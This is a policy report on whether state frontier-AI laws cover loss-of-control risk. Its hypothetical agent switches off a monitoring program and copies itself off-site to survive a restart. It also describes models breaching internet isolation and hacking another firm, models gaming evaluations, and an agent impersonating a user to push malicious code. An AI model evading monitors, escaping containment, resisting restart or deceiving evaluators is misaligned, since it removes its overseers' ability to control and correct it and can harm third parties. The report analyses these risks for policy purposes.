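# Do Light-Touch AI Rules Cover Loss-of-Control Risk?

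## Loss of control and the four light-touch tools

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most powerful AI models. All three laws are light-touch. They work through disclosure or incentives, and developers don't need a state's permission to build, use or release a model. Light-touch rules rely on four tools: transparency (developers publish safety plans and report incidents), certification (private bodies check developers against a standard), liability (courts award damages after harm) and whistleblower protection (for employees who report dangers that their employer keeps quiet). The dangers named in all three laws include an AI system evading human control. Safety researchers and supporters of light-touch rules disagree about whether the four tools cover that danger.

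### Loss of control, misalignment and misuse

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. Chatbots act against their developers' intentions every day, for example by inventing a citation, but this is not loss of control if the developer can promptly fix the fault or withdraw the product.

In a hypothetical case, a company gives an AI agent (a model that can run programs and use tools without step-by-step instructions) the job of speeding up the company's software overnight. The agent finds that a monitoring program is slowing the servers and turns it off. It then copies itself to a rented machine outside the company so that the routine 6 a.m. restart will not interrupt the job. No one has asked it to do either, and no hacker is involved. The engineers arrive to find a gap of several hours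 in their logs, and they cannot tell how many copies are running or where.

Researchers call a system misaligned if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. This can happen because developers train a model by rewarding some outputs over others, rather than writing its aims in code, and the aims it ends up with may differ from the ones they intended. Misalignment does not always lead to loss of control. If the engineers in the example had noticed the agent's habits in testing and retrained it, the system would have been misaligned, but they would have kept control of it.

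Misuse differs from loss of control because the system does what its user wants and the harmful purpose is the user's, as when a person gets a model's help in making a nerve agent. The legislative findings in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) make roughly this distinction, between "malicious uses" and "malfunctions", and list loss of control among the dangers. One borderline case is the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that hold what it has learned). The thief takes the model out of its developer's control, but a person is still directing it, so this is closer to misuse. The distinction matters for policy because many defences against misuse, such as screening customers or refusing dangerous requests, limit what the public can do with a model, and the overnight agent never dealt with the public.

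### How each tool should reduce risk

Transparency means that a developer publishes which capabilities it regards as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. Researchers, journalists, customers and officials can then compare this plan with rival companies' plans and with the developer's own conduct. Incident reports give the state a record of what goes wrong, so that legislators don't have to rely on speculation when they next write rules.

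In certification, a third party checks developers against a set standard. California has chosen a voluntary version. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that the state will designate private bodies, called independent verification organizations, to audit AI developers; no developer has to commission an audit, but a court may consider one if someone later sues.

Liability gives developers a financial reason to prevent harm. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $2 billion in damage. A developer that expects to pay for the damage faces an expected cost of $2 million, so it gains by spending anything up to that amount to remove the risk. Regulators don't have to know which precautions work, because the company has its own reason to find out. The three state laws add little to existing liability. The California Legislature left existing legal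 remedies in place but created no new one for victims, while New York and Illinois state explicitly that their laws give private parties no new right to sue. A victim would have to rely on the ordinary law of negligence and defective products.

Whistleblower protection brings out information that a company hides. The first people to see an alarming test result usually work for the developer, and they risk their jobs if they talk about it. A law against retaliation reduces that risk. SB 53 gives this protection to covered employees, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents.

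The tools should also support one another. Once a safety plan is public, an auditor can check the company against it, an employee who sees the company ignore it has a definite violation to report, and a plaintiff's lawyer can use it in court as evidence of what the company knew. A fair assessment of light-touch rules therefore has to consider the four tools together, since one may make up for a weakness in another.

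### What California's SB 53 requires

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first US state law aimed at catastrophic risk from the most advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

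The law applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, and most of the duties apply only to large developers. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reports estimates that only a few models had crossed the computing threshold, with more expected soon. It also warns that better training methods could produce risky models below the threshold. The Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year, starting by January 1, 2027, on whether to change the thresholds.

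The main duty is to publish a frontier AI framework, the document in which a large developer describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. It has to cover ten topics, among them:

- the thresholds at which a model's capabilities count as dangerous, and the safeguards that follow
- the use of outside assessors
- the security of unreleased model weights
- the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

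The developer chooses what its framework says. For instance, it could write that it makes little use of outside assessors and still have covered the topic. But once it publishes the framework, it must comply with it, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days, along with a justification. So SB 53 makes a company's promises binding without setting a minimum for what they contain. Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither state explicitly requires any specific test.

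A developer must also publish a transparency report on or before the day it releases a new frontier model. Smaller frontier developers must include basic information such as intended uses and restrictions. Large ones must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material.

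Internal deployment, the use of a working model inside the company that built it, does not trigger a release report. Instead, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every three months by default, but can set another "reasonable schedule". The summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law.

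Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and large developers must not mislead about whether they follow their frameworks. Good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time are not violations.

How much of this bears on loss of control depends on two definitions. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things in that incident: giving "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it; or "evading the control of its frontier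 developer or user". The law therefore expressly covers loss of control if it threatens harm on this scale.

The other definition governs what developers have to report. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. unauthorized access to model weights, or tampering with them or stealing them, if someone dies or is hurt as a result
2. actual harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
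3. "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
4. a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

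Only the fourth kind can occur before anyone gets hurt. The overnight agent disabled a monitor and left the company's network but injured nobody, so its escape does not meet the third definition, even though it is a textbook loss of control. The company has to report it only if turning off a monitor is a "deceptive technique" and the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A cautious company lawyer might decide that both conditions are met, but another lawyer could fairly disagree. SB 53 defines neither "deceptive techniques" nor "loss of control".

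The penalty for breaking any of these rules, including the developer's own framework, depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. For a company just over the revenue line, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a far smaller share. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so the Act sets no fine for smaller ones that fail to report incidents, even though they have the same duty to report.

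### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments to New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, bringing it closer to California's law, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Both laws use California's thresholds and repeat its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word, so the definitions apply to the overnight agent in the same way in all three states. The laws differ in timing, checking and enforcement.

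| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
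| Registration of large developers | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed yearly |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Large developers must register to operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois, but they can do so without showing that the model is safe. The registration form set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers only names, addresses, owners and contact people. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires much the same information for registration. A developer meets the registration requirement by filing and paying its share of the administrative costs, and one that does not file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

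New York went further than California in one respect that the table leaves out, by giving a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write rules. The office may consider further reporting requirements without going back to the legislature. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that registration had opened and that the Attorney General had set up an AI unit to enforce the law.

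The leading developers do business in all three states, so the laws have effects well beyond those states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws as a de facto national standard.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 is a much less demanding version of *SB 1047*, an earlier bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener, which passed both houses of the California legislature in 2024. *SB 1047* went well beyond disclosure. It would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or from using such a model for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance. This would have covered much internal deployment too. Before training a model, developers would have needed safety protocols and the ability to shut it down completely. They would also have faced yearly outside audits and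 oversight by a new state board.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting mainly to its scope. He wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that focusing only on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting. He wrote that California cannot wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that "safety protocols must be adopted", but he wanted them based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities are developing.

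Newsom then convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its report in June 2025. Wiener wrote its recommendations into SB 53, and Newsom signed the new bill a year to the day after the veto. The objection to size thresholds also applies to SB 53, which covers only models above a computing threshold. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risk in future and that new legislation may then be necessary. SB 53 differed most from the vetoed bill in how much it required of the companies it covered.

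The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the provisions that had been dropped by the time the bill returned. They include the shutdown requirement, the duties that applied before training, the yearly audits and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Also dropped were penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the fine for a first violation could have reached $10 million.

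The shutdown requirement was probably the bill's most relevant provision for loss of control. A company that has to be able to stop its model must at least know where the model is running, which the engineers in the overnight example did not. Critics had called the requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, because a developer cannot switch off a copy that somebody else has downloaded. But the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described the duty as covering only models a developer directly controls, which weakens that criticism.

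SB 53 then shrank again on its way through the legislature in 2025. To meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators:

- removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- took contractors out of the whistleblower protections
- replaced public risk assessments of internally used models with confidential summaries
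- narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

The last change removed a rule in the older bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which had counted a model's autonomous behaviour as an incident if it raised the risk of critical harm, whether or not harm followed.

New York's bill also lost its stricter provisions. An earlier version of the RAISE Act prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million. Neither provision is in the final law. The dropped clauses show that drafters were considering loss of control, and that the final laws omit the provisions aimed most directly at it. They do not prove that the remaining provisions are inadequate, since legislators may have been right to think the stricter rules unworkable or too early.

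### Four hard cases

Whether the remaining tools are enough depends on how well they work in the four cases where they are most likely to miss a loss of control.

- All four tools work by changing what people and companies do. Can they restrain a misaligned system that acts on its own, perhaps without its developer knowing?
- A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before the public hears of it. Who outside the company would learn of a problem in that time, and could they do anything about it?
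- Safety plans rely on tests that find dangerous capabilities before they cause harm. What happens if a capability appears suddenly, or the tests miss it?
- Certification in California is voluntary, and breaking a published promise costs at most $1 million per violation. What do the rules achieve against a developer that ignores the incentive or decides to pay?

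## The case for light-touch rules and against stronger ones now

The writers and policy analysts who favour light-touch rules for now base their case mainly on timing, and they don't have to claim that the four tools would stop every loss of control. Nobody knows how the most advanced AI systems will work in a few years, or which of the feared dangers will prove real. A legislature that writes strict rules today will therefore probably get them wrong, and wrong rules are hard to remove. Rules that produce information do less harm if they prove unnecessary, and they help legislators write better rules later.

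Supporters of this position have very different expectations about AI. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, thinks machines will probably surpass humans at all mental work within 20 years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change society over decades, much as electricity did. All three have addressed loss of control directly.

Ball was senior policy adviser for AI and emerging technology in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). He co-wrote the Trump administration's AI Action Plan there, then joined the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The think tank's announcement, *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026), gives July 6, 2026 as his first day at OpenAI. Stronger rules would bind OpenAI, though he made most of the arguments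 below before he took the job.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor claim that people can keep control of AI without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. The journalist Derek Thompson praised the essay highly in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), then asked what would follow if it were wrong and AI began to improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in May 2026 with a second Knight Institute essay, but it concerns misuse, so their case on loss of control has to come from the 2025 essay.

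### Uncertainty about the risk

Ball set out his view in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit concerned about AI, on September 24, 2025, five days before Newsom signed SB 53. He put the chance of superintelligence, meaning AI robustly better than humans in every cognitive domain, at 80 to 90% within 20 years. But he considers the odds that such a system would decide on its own to turn against people "quite low", though not zero.

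Ball argues that a system that wanted power would do better to create economic value than to use force, since the most successful conquerors of modern times have been businesses. This counts against a violent uprising, but it doesn't rule out a quieter loss of control. Control would be lost if a system gained money and influence that its developer never meant it to have and the developer could no longer stop it, even if everybody grew richer. Ball comes close to conceding this when he says that a prosperous world with aligned AI would be very hard to tell from a prosperous world without it.

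He also expects the physical world to slow things down, because connecting AI to machinery will take decades. He thinks a rogue system is unlikely to arise by accident and that somebody would have to build one on purpose.

That last claim now looks weaker. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company's models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet during a security test. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of the tasks it had set them.

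Light-touch advocates can reply that this was not a full escape. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Samuel Hammond distinguishes an AI that misbehaves from a true "rogue AI", which has left its servers and is acting to evade human control. *On the Loose* (2026), from Ball's former think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, does say that the system had "gone rogue", but adds that the models' weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, so somebody could have cut the power if all else had failed. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asks whether a smarter version would have covered its tracks or resisted being turned off.

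Ball has a different fear, that people will gradually give up control. *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (The Harvard Crimson, October 2026) reported that he urged an audience to reject the industry's assumption that machines will inevitably replace humans as the driving force of society. If he is right that this is the greater danger, laws written around rogue AI address the wrong one.

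Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, by which they mean that further research could show the true risk is zero. The risk from the asteroid YR4 was speculative in this sense. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032, but it was always either going to hit or miss, and better measurements settled the question. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative, because no amount of further observation is likely to show whether one will happen.

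Their main reason for doubt is that a company gives a system important decisions only after it has done well with less important ones. If a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it anything consequential to run. They accept that a system might behave well in testing and badly afterwards, but they regard deception as an engineering problem. They point out that developers can examine a model's internals and that AI also helps to detect deception.

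All this depends on tests that reveal how a system will behave later. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert report behind SB 53, cites new evidence suggesting that models can often detect when someone is evaluating them. If so, a misaligned system could pass all the early trials that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when experts disagree this much, legislatures shouldn't use the usual method of multiplying each outcome's probability by its severity. Forecasters have no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the state in a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Ball applies a similar standard. He will bet his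 own money on his view of the future, but he wouldn't recommend laws that bind everyone else when he is only 60 or 70% confident in it.

But not knowing the probability doesn't show that it is low. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ball, puts the chance of a rogue-AI catastrophe at around 10%. A legislator who found even a 1% chance plausible would have reason to act.

### Rules that are hard to undo

"Regulation invites path dependency," Ball told Wiblin, meaning that early choices narrow the later ones. His main example is open models, whose weights anyone can download. A government worried about loss of control might restrict them, and then discover that wide access had been the best protection against a few companies holding all the power. Ball says he wouldn't settle the question now because he doesn't know whether open models will turn out well or badly.

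A second example is how models learn. Developers want models that can pick up new skills as they work. They might do this by giving a model a very large working memory, in which case Ball thinks the rules would hardly need to change. Or they might build a model that updates its own weights as it works, and safety tests done before release would then cover a version no longer in use. Ball doesn't want a law to assume either outcome.

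He expects SB 53's computing threshold to age poorly. He and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, have proposed regulating companies according to how much they spend on AI research and development, because big companies already track that figure for tax purposes.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if a law classifies decisions only as fully automated or not, a system with clever partial oversight may face the same burdens as one with none. Companies then have less reason to invent better ways of supervising AI.

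Ball also worries that groups whose jobs AI threatens, such as teachers' unions, will try to use the legal powers of a board set up to watch for catastrophes for their own ends. He raised this objection to the oversight body in the original version of *SB 1047*.

In early 2025 he wrote in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that "we do not currently know how to govern AI". He wanted private bodies, under government oversight, to experiment first, because they can change course faster than a state that must apply its laws consistently. He compared much of AI policy to a debate over environmental permits aboard a spaceship bound for Mars. One reader replied that permits would quickly become a priority if someone on board planned to pour toxic chemicals into the water supply.

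The stronger objection is that path dependency is also a reason not to wait. Bommasani and colleagues studied the early internet and drew a lesson nearly opposite to Ball's. They found that initial technical decisions persisted even as risks emerged, so policymakers should consider safety while the design is still open. Companies will build their habits, products and data centres around an absence of rules just as they would around a bad rule. Wiblin made the related argument in the interview that legislators could pass rules slightly early, see how they work in practice and revise them, although he granted that legislatures often fail to revise anything.

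Ball accepts early action when a danger is well defined. For example, he approves of the US government's work to replace existing encryption before the arrival of quantum computers that could break it. His disagreement with safety researchers is therefore partly about whether loss of control is a well-defined problem yet. Some of the problem is, because engineers don't need a theory of superintelligence to say that an agent shouldn't be able to switch off its own monitor.

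### What restrictions would cost

Ball argues that a serious attempt to prevent rogue AI would be extremely intrusive. One builder with bad intentions might be enough to cause a catastrophe, he says, so governments would have to monitor all the world's computing power and license its buyers, much as they control uranium. They would also need an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. He thinks this would restrict what ordinary people can do with computers and greatly expand surveillance of private life.

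It would also concentrate power. In June 2026, after the Trump administration moved to classify AI testing procedures and centralize oversight, Ball warned that a government monopoly on AI could end very badly (Richmond, 2026, *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI Could Lead to 'Very Scary Outcomes'*). He also called that month's executive order on AI a mistake (Hashim, *The best AI bill yet may not get far*).

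Narayanan and Kapoor's May 2026 essay offers a way to measure how drastic a rule is. They call a government intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it has three marks:

- It is precautionary, restricting activity because of harm that people expect rather than harm that has occurred.
- It restricts the liberty of people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration.

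An intervention needn't have all three features, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. Voluntary testing before release needs relatively little. Keeping powerful AI out of most people's hands needs much more, and the paper predicts that such an effort would escalate. Nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, and freely downloadable models trail the best ones by only months. To limit access, governments would have to license releases and restrict open models, and they might end up controlling which research anyone could publish.

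Supporters of light-touch rules cite encryption as a warning against stronger ones. US officials once restricted its export, proposed back doors for the government and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

This argument is much weaker when the danger is loss of control. With misuse, a rule on developers burdens them for crimes that other people commit. But when the overnight agent escaped, no criminal was involved, and the company that trained and ran it was directly responsible. A duty to contain it would therefore not have the second mark. A state law passed by both houses and signed by the governor doesn't have the third. A bill like *SB 1047* was precautionary, but Narayanan and Kapoor accept that precaution can be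 right if the justification is strong enough.

Ball's cost estimate has a similar weakness: it is based on worldwide licensing of computers, the most expensive response to loss of control, though legislators have considered much cheaper ones, such as outside audits. Wiblin pressed him on this, listing measures that would suit a 10% risk, including research into how models work internally, more reliable training, transparency requirements, and AI systems that monitor other AI systems. Ball agreed that all of them would help in many futures but maintained that rogue AI in particular would call for something like nuclear controls.

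The physicist Max Tegmark raised a different objection in a debate with Ball that Shapira hosted. He pointed out that companies selling medicines, cars or aeroplanes must first satisfy independent experts that the benefits outweigh the harms, and he asked for the same treatment of superintelligence. In his interview, Ball says that a drug is a single product that stays the same for every patient, while AI products change all the time, so he would rather supervise the whole company, as regulators do with banks. That is a reason to supervise companies rather than approve each product, but it doesn't show that oversight should wait.

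### Collecting evidence first

Bommasani and colleagues borrow the term "evidence dilemma" from the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts. Policymakers who act early on thin evidence may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in capabilities could leave society unprepared or make it too late to reduce the risk.

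They propose a "trust but verify" approach. Because companies know most about the technology, the state would let them design their own safety practices, but would require them to publish what they do and encourage outsiders to check it. The evidence needn't come from past disasters. People can know that a nuclear weapon would do great harm without seeing one explode, and policymakers can learn from simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries.

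In June 2025 they put loss of control among the risks for which evidence was unclear but growing. Some experts thought society-wide harm from such risks was decades away, while others thought it could come within months. By November 2026 the evidence had grown stronger. Ziosi, Singer and their co-authors wrote in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a successor report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that risks once hypothetical had become "serious, documented concerns". They still restated the dilemma, and described SB 53 as a critical first step that should not be "the final chapter". Ball advised on that report before he moved to OpenAI.

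Ball's record shows how the approach might work. He opposed SB 1047 in 2024, partly because he thought its liability provisions were premature and that it rested on too much confidence about catastrophic risk. Within about a month of the bill's final amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason through problems step by step. Ball concluded that AI would soon become much more capable, and a year later he supported SB 53.

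In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in February 2026, Ball wrote that society relies mainly on faith in the leading AI companies. He opposed safety standards "at this time" because he doubted that officials could design good ones, and thought they would more likely make safety worse. He called trusting the companies "the best option on the table". But SB 53 has no mechanism for proactively checking that a company follows its own plan. Ball compared this with a law that made firms publish their accounts in a world without auditors, and he expected the time for independent verification to come within a year or two. A month earlier, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which Ball co-authored, had called for rigorous outside assessment of the leading companies.

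So California has enacted rules that rely more on trusting companies than on verifying what they say. Some people who share the concern about bad early rules would add more verification now. *Import AI 456* (Clark, 2026) describes a proposal called "radical optionality", under which governments would spend heavily today to keep good choices open later. Companies would publish some information and report some of it to an agency, and third parties would audit both. Its proponents are wary of counterproductive rules but not much concerned about the cost of useful preparations.

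Waiting for evidence works only if the evidence comes before the harm. An investigator of the July 2026 incident, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that might be the last. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* claims more broadly that once-theoretical arguments about loss of control are now coming true. Light-touch advocates' own tool, SB 53, may collect little of the early evidence their strategy depends on, because most of the incidents it makes reportable involve actual harm.

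### Other defences

The last part of the case is that society can limit the damage from a misaligned system without strict rules on developers. Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path to loss of control into two steps: AI becomes more capable and so gains power, and powerful AI then acts against people's interests. Many safety researchers concentrate on the second step and try to make powerful systems want the right things. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power in the first place, and in the 2025 essay they borrow the means from ordinary engineering and computer security:

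- Auditing checks before release, and at intervals afterwards, how well a system does what it is supposed to do.
- Monitoring alerts staff when a system departs from its expected behaviour, so that they can step in.
- Fail-safes return a malfunctioning system to a safe state, and circuit breakers stop it automatically if it crosses a safety threshold.
- Least privilege gives a system only the access that its task requires.

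Under least privilege, the overnight agent, which was assigned to speed up software, would have had no permission to turn off a monitor or copy files to a machine outside the company. A circuit breaker could have halted it when the logs stopped. Companies can use these controls without solving the problem of giving an AI the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to adopt them largely out of self-interest, since poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, and they say that regulation "can and should" add to the pressure.

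The controls help only if the developer installs them and they work. SB 53 does not specifically require any of them. OpenAI isolated its models from the internet in July 2026, but the models found a way through.

For harm that gets past these controls, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They recommend policies that would help whatever AI turns out to be: stronger democratic institutions, research on AI risks, more technical expertise in government, early warning systems, transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They also favour spreading AI widely, including through open models, but admit that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They endorse liability more cautiously, because courts may struggle to establish what caused a harm and the threat of lawsuits may discourage useful technology.

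Ball's list is similar. In Wiblin's summary, Ball looks for "robust" steps that people are unlikely to regret. One is transparency, which informs the public and makes a company think harder about plans that a court may later read. Others are research into how models work internally, monitoring of how people use them, and identity checks on customers who buy large amounts of computing power. Ball doesn't expect any single step to be complete, and describes government risk management as a series of "95% solutions". The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the cost of one such measure at $84 million a year or more. That money would fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that would draw up guidelines for rapid jumps in AI capability.

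Resilience can replace stronger rules only if governments build it. In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call the US government's record on this underwhelming, and note that even transparency and auditing, which both camps support, have not yet led to concrete federal action. Resilience also helps the victims of an escaped system more than the people trying to stop it. A hospital with well-patched software is safer from the overnight agent, but the engineers still don't know where the agent's copies are running.

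Ball doesn't think private defences will be enough for the worst cases. He told Wiblin that government is best placed to deal with catastrophic risks, because markets, insurance and lawsuits may not handle very rare disasters efficiently. He said he wants "some sort of supervisory function over the frontier labs", covering rogue AI as well as misuse. He left open whether that should mean transparency rules or a new supervisory body.

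## The case that these tools leave loss of control uncovered

Safety researchers who find the four tools inadequate mostly agree that evidence is worth collecting. They doubt that it will arrive in time, or reach anybody able to act on it, if what has gone wrong is a loss of control. Their objections amount to an argument with four premises:

1. The harm may be irreversible, so tools that act afterwards come too late.
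2. The developer holds the evidence.
3. The riskiest use of a model may come before its release.
4. Incentives bind only those who respond to them.

If these premises hold, a state could enforce SB 53 flawlessly and still fail to prevent a loss of control.

### The four premises

Product law can usually correct a failure after it happens. If a carmaker sells faulty brakes, it recalls the cars, the victims sue and regulators tighten the standard. An AI system that has escaped and can resist correction may make these remedies impossible. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on outside supervision of AI companies, argues that older industries developed their safety checks for slower technologies and for harms that people could mostly undo. The paper considers it an irreversible decision to let a system run faster than humans can respond, because doing so gives away control.

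Misaligned systems that act on their own are a hard case because the harm they cause may be impossible to undo. The overnight agent acted within one night, while SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report most incidents and a lawsuit can take years.

The premise about evidence explains why sudden jumps in capability are a problem. Outsiders who want to test a car can buy one, crash it and take it apart. They can't do this with a frontier model, Hadfield (2026) points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, because its methods are trade secrets and universities can't afford to build their own. Brundage and colleagues write that even when assessors see non-public information, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessments. So a developer's staff will probably see a jump in capability first, and everyone else will depend on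 them to report it.

The developer's own evidence may be poor too. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher, warned that AI systems already adjust their behaviour in tests to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

The third premise concerns internal deployment. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) finds that companies report only voluntarily and sporadically on how far they have handed work to AI, and that each uses its own measures. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. California requires confidential summaries of internal risk, but these can contain only what the developer has chosen to assess.

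Finally, incentives only work on companies that care about them. *Who Can Say No?* makes this point about voluntary contracts, which bind "least when it matters most" because a laboratory facing a halt to years of work can withdraw, restructure or move the work out of the contract's reach. California's certification is also voluntary, so developers who don't care about the incentive can ignore it. Nor can a $1 million fine deter the overnight agent itself, though it may change what the agent's owner does next.

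The case depends most on irreversibility. Drug and chemical companies also know more about their products than regulators do, take risks before anything goes on sale and sometimes break rules. States have usually responded by learning from failures and tightening the law, which works as long as people can recover from the failures. But irreversibility is also the premise with the least direct evidence, since OpenAI could still have cut the power in the July 2026 incident. The premises about evidence and internal use are better documented, but on their own they would justify better reporting rather than a power to stop a model.

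### Christiano's estimate

The more likely such harm is, the more its irreversibility matters. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He opened a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026 by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks the odds are "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

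Christiano gave a lower figure for the next year alone. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down.

One of his reasons is the speed of AI progress. He sees perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path, and he doubts that companies' risk assessment and governance are mature enough for them to notice when things start to go wrong. His other reason is that training rewards a system for getting a high score rather than for helping, and more capable systems are learning to game the grading. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his example of a Claude agent that, during a British safety evaluation, posed as a second user to persuade a human to accept its malicious code.

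These figures are personal judgements, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to making policy from such forecasts applies to them. Christiano stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for OpenAI's board. He also favours a pause in work on training algorithms until the companies improve their security, though he admits that few people share that view, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

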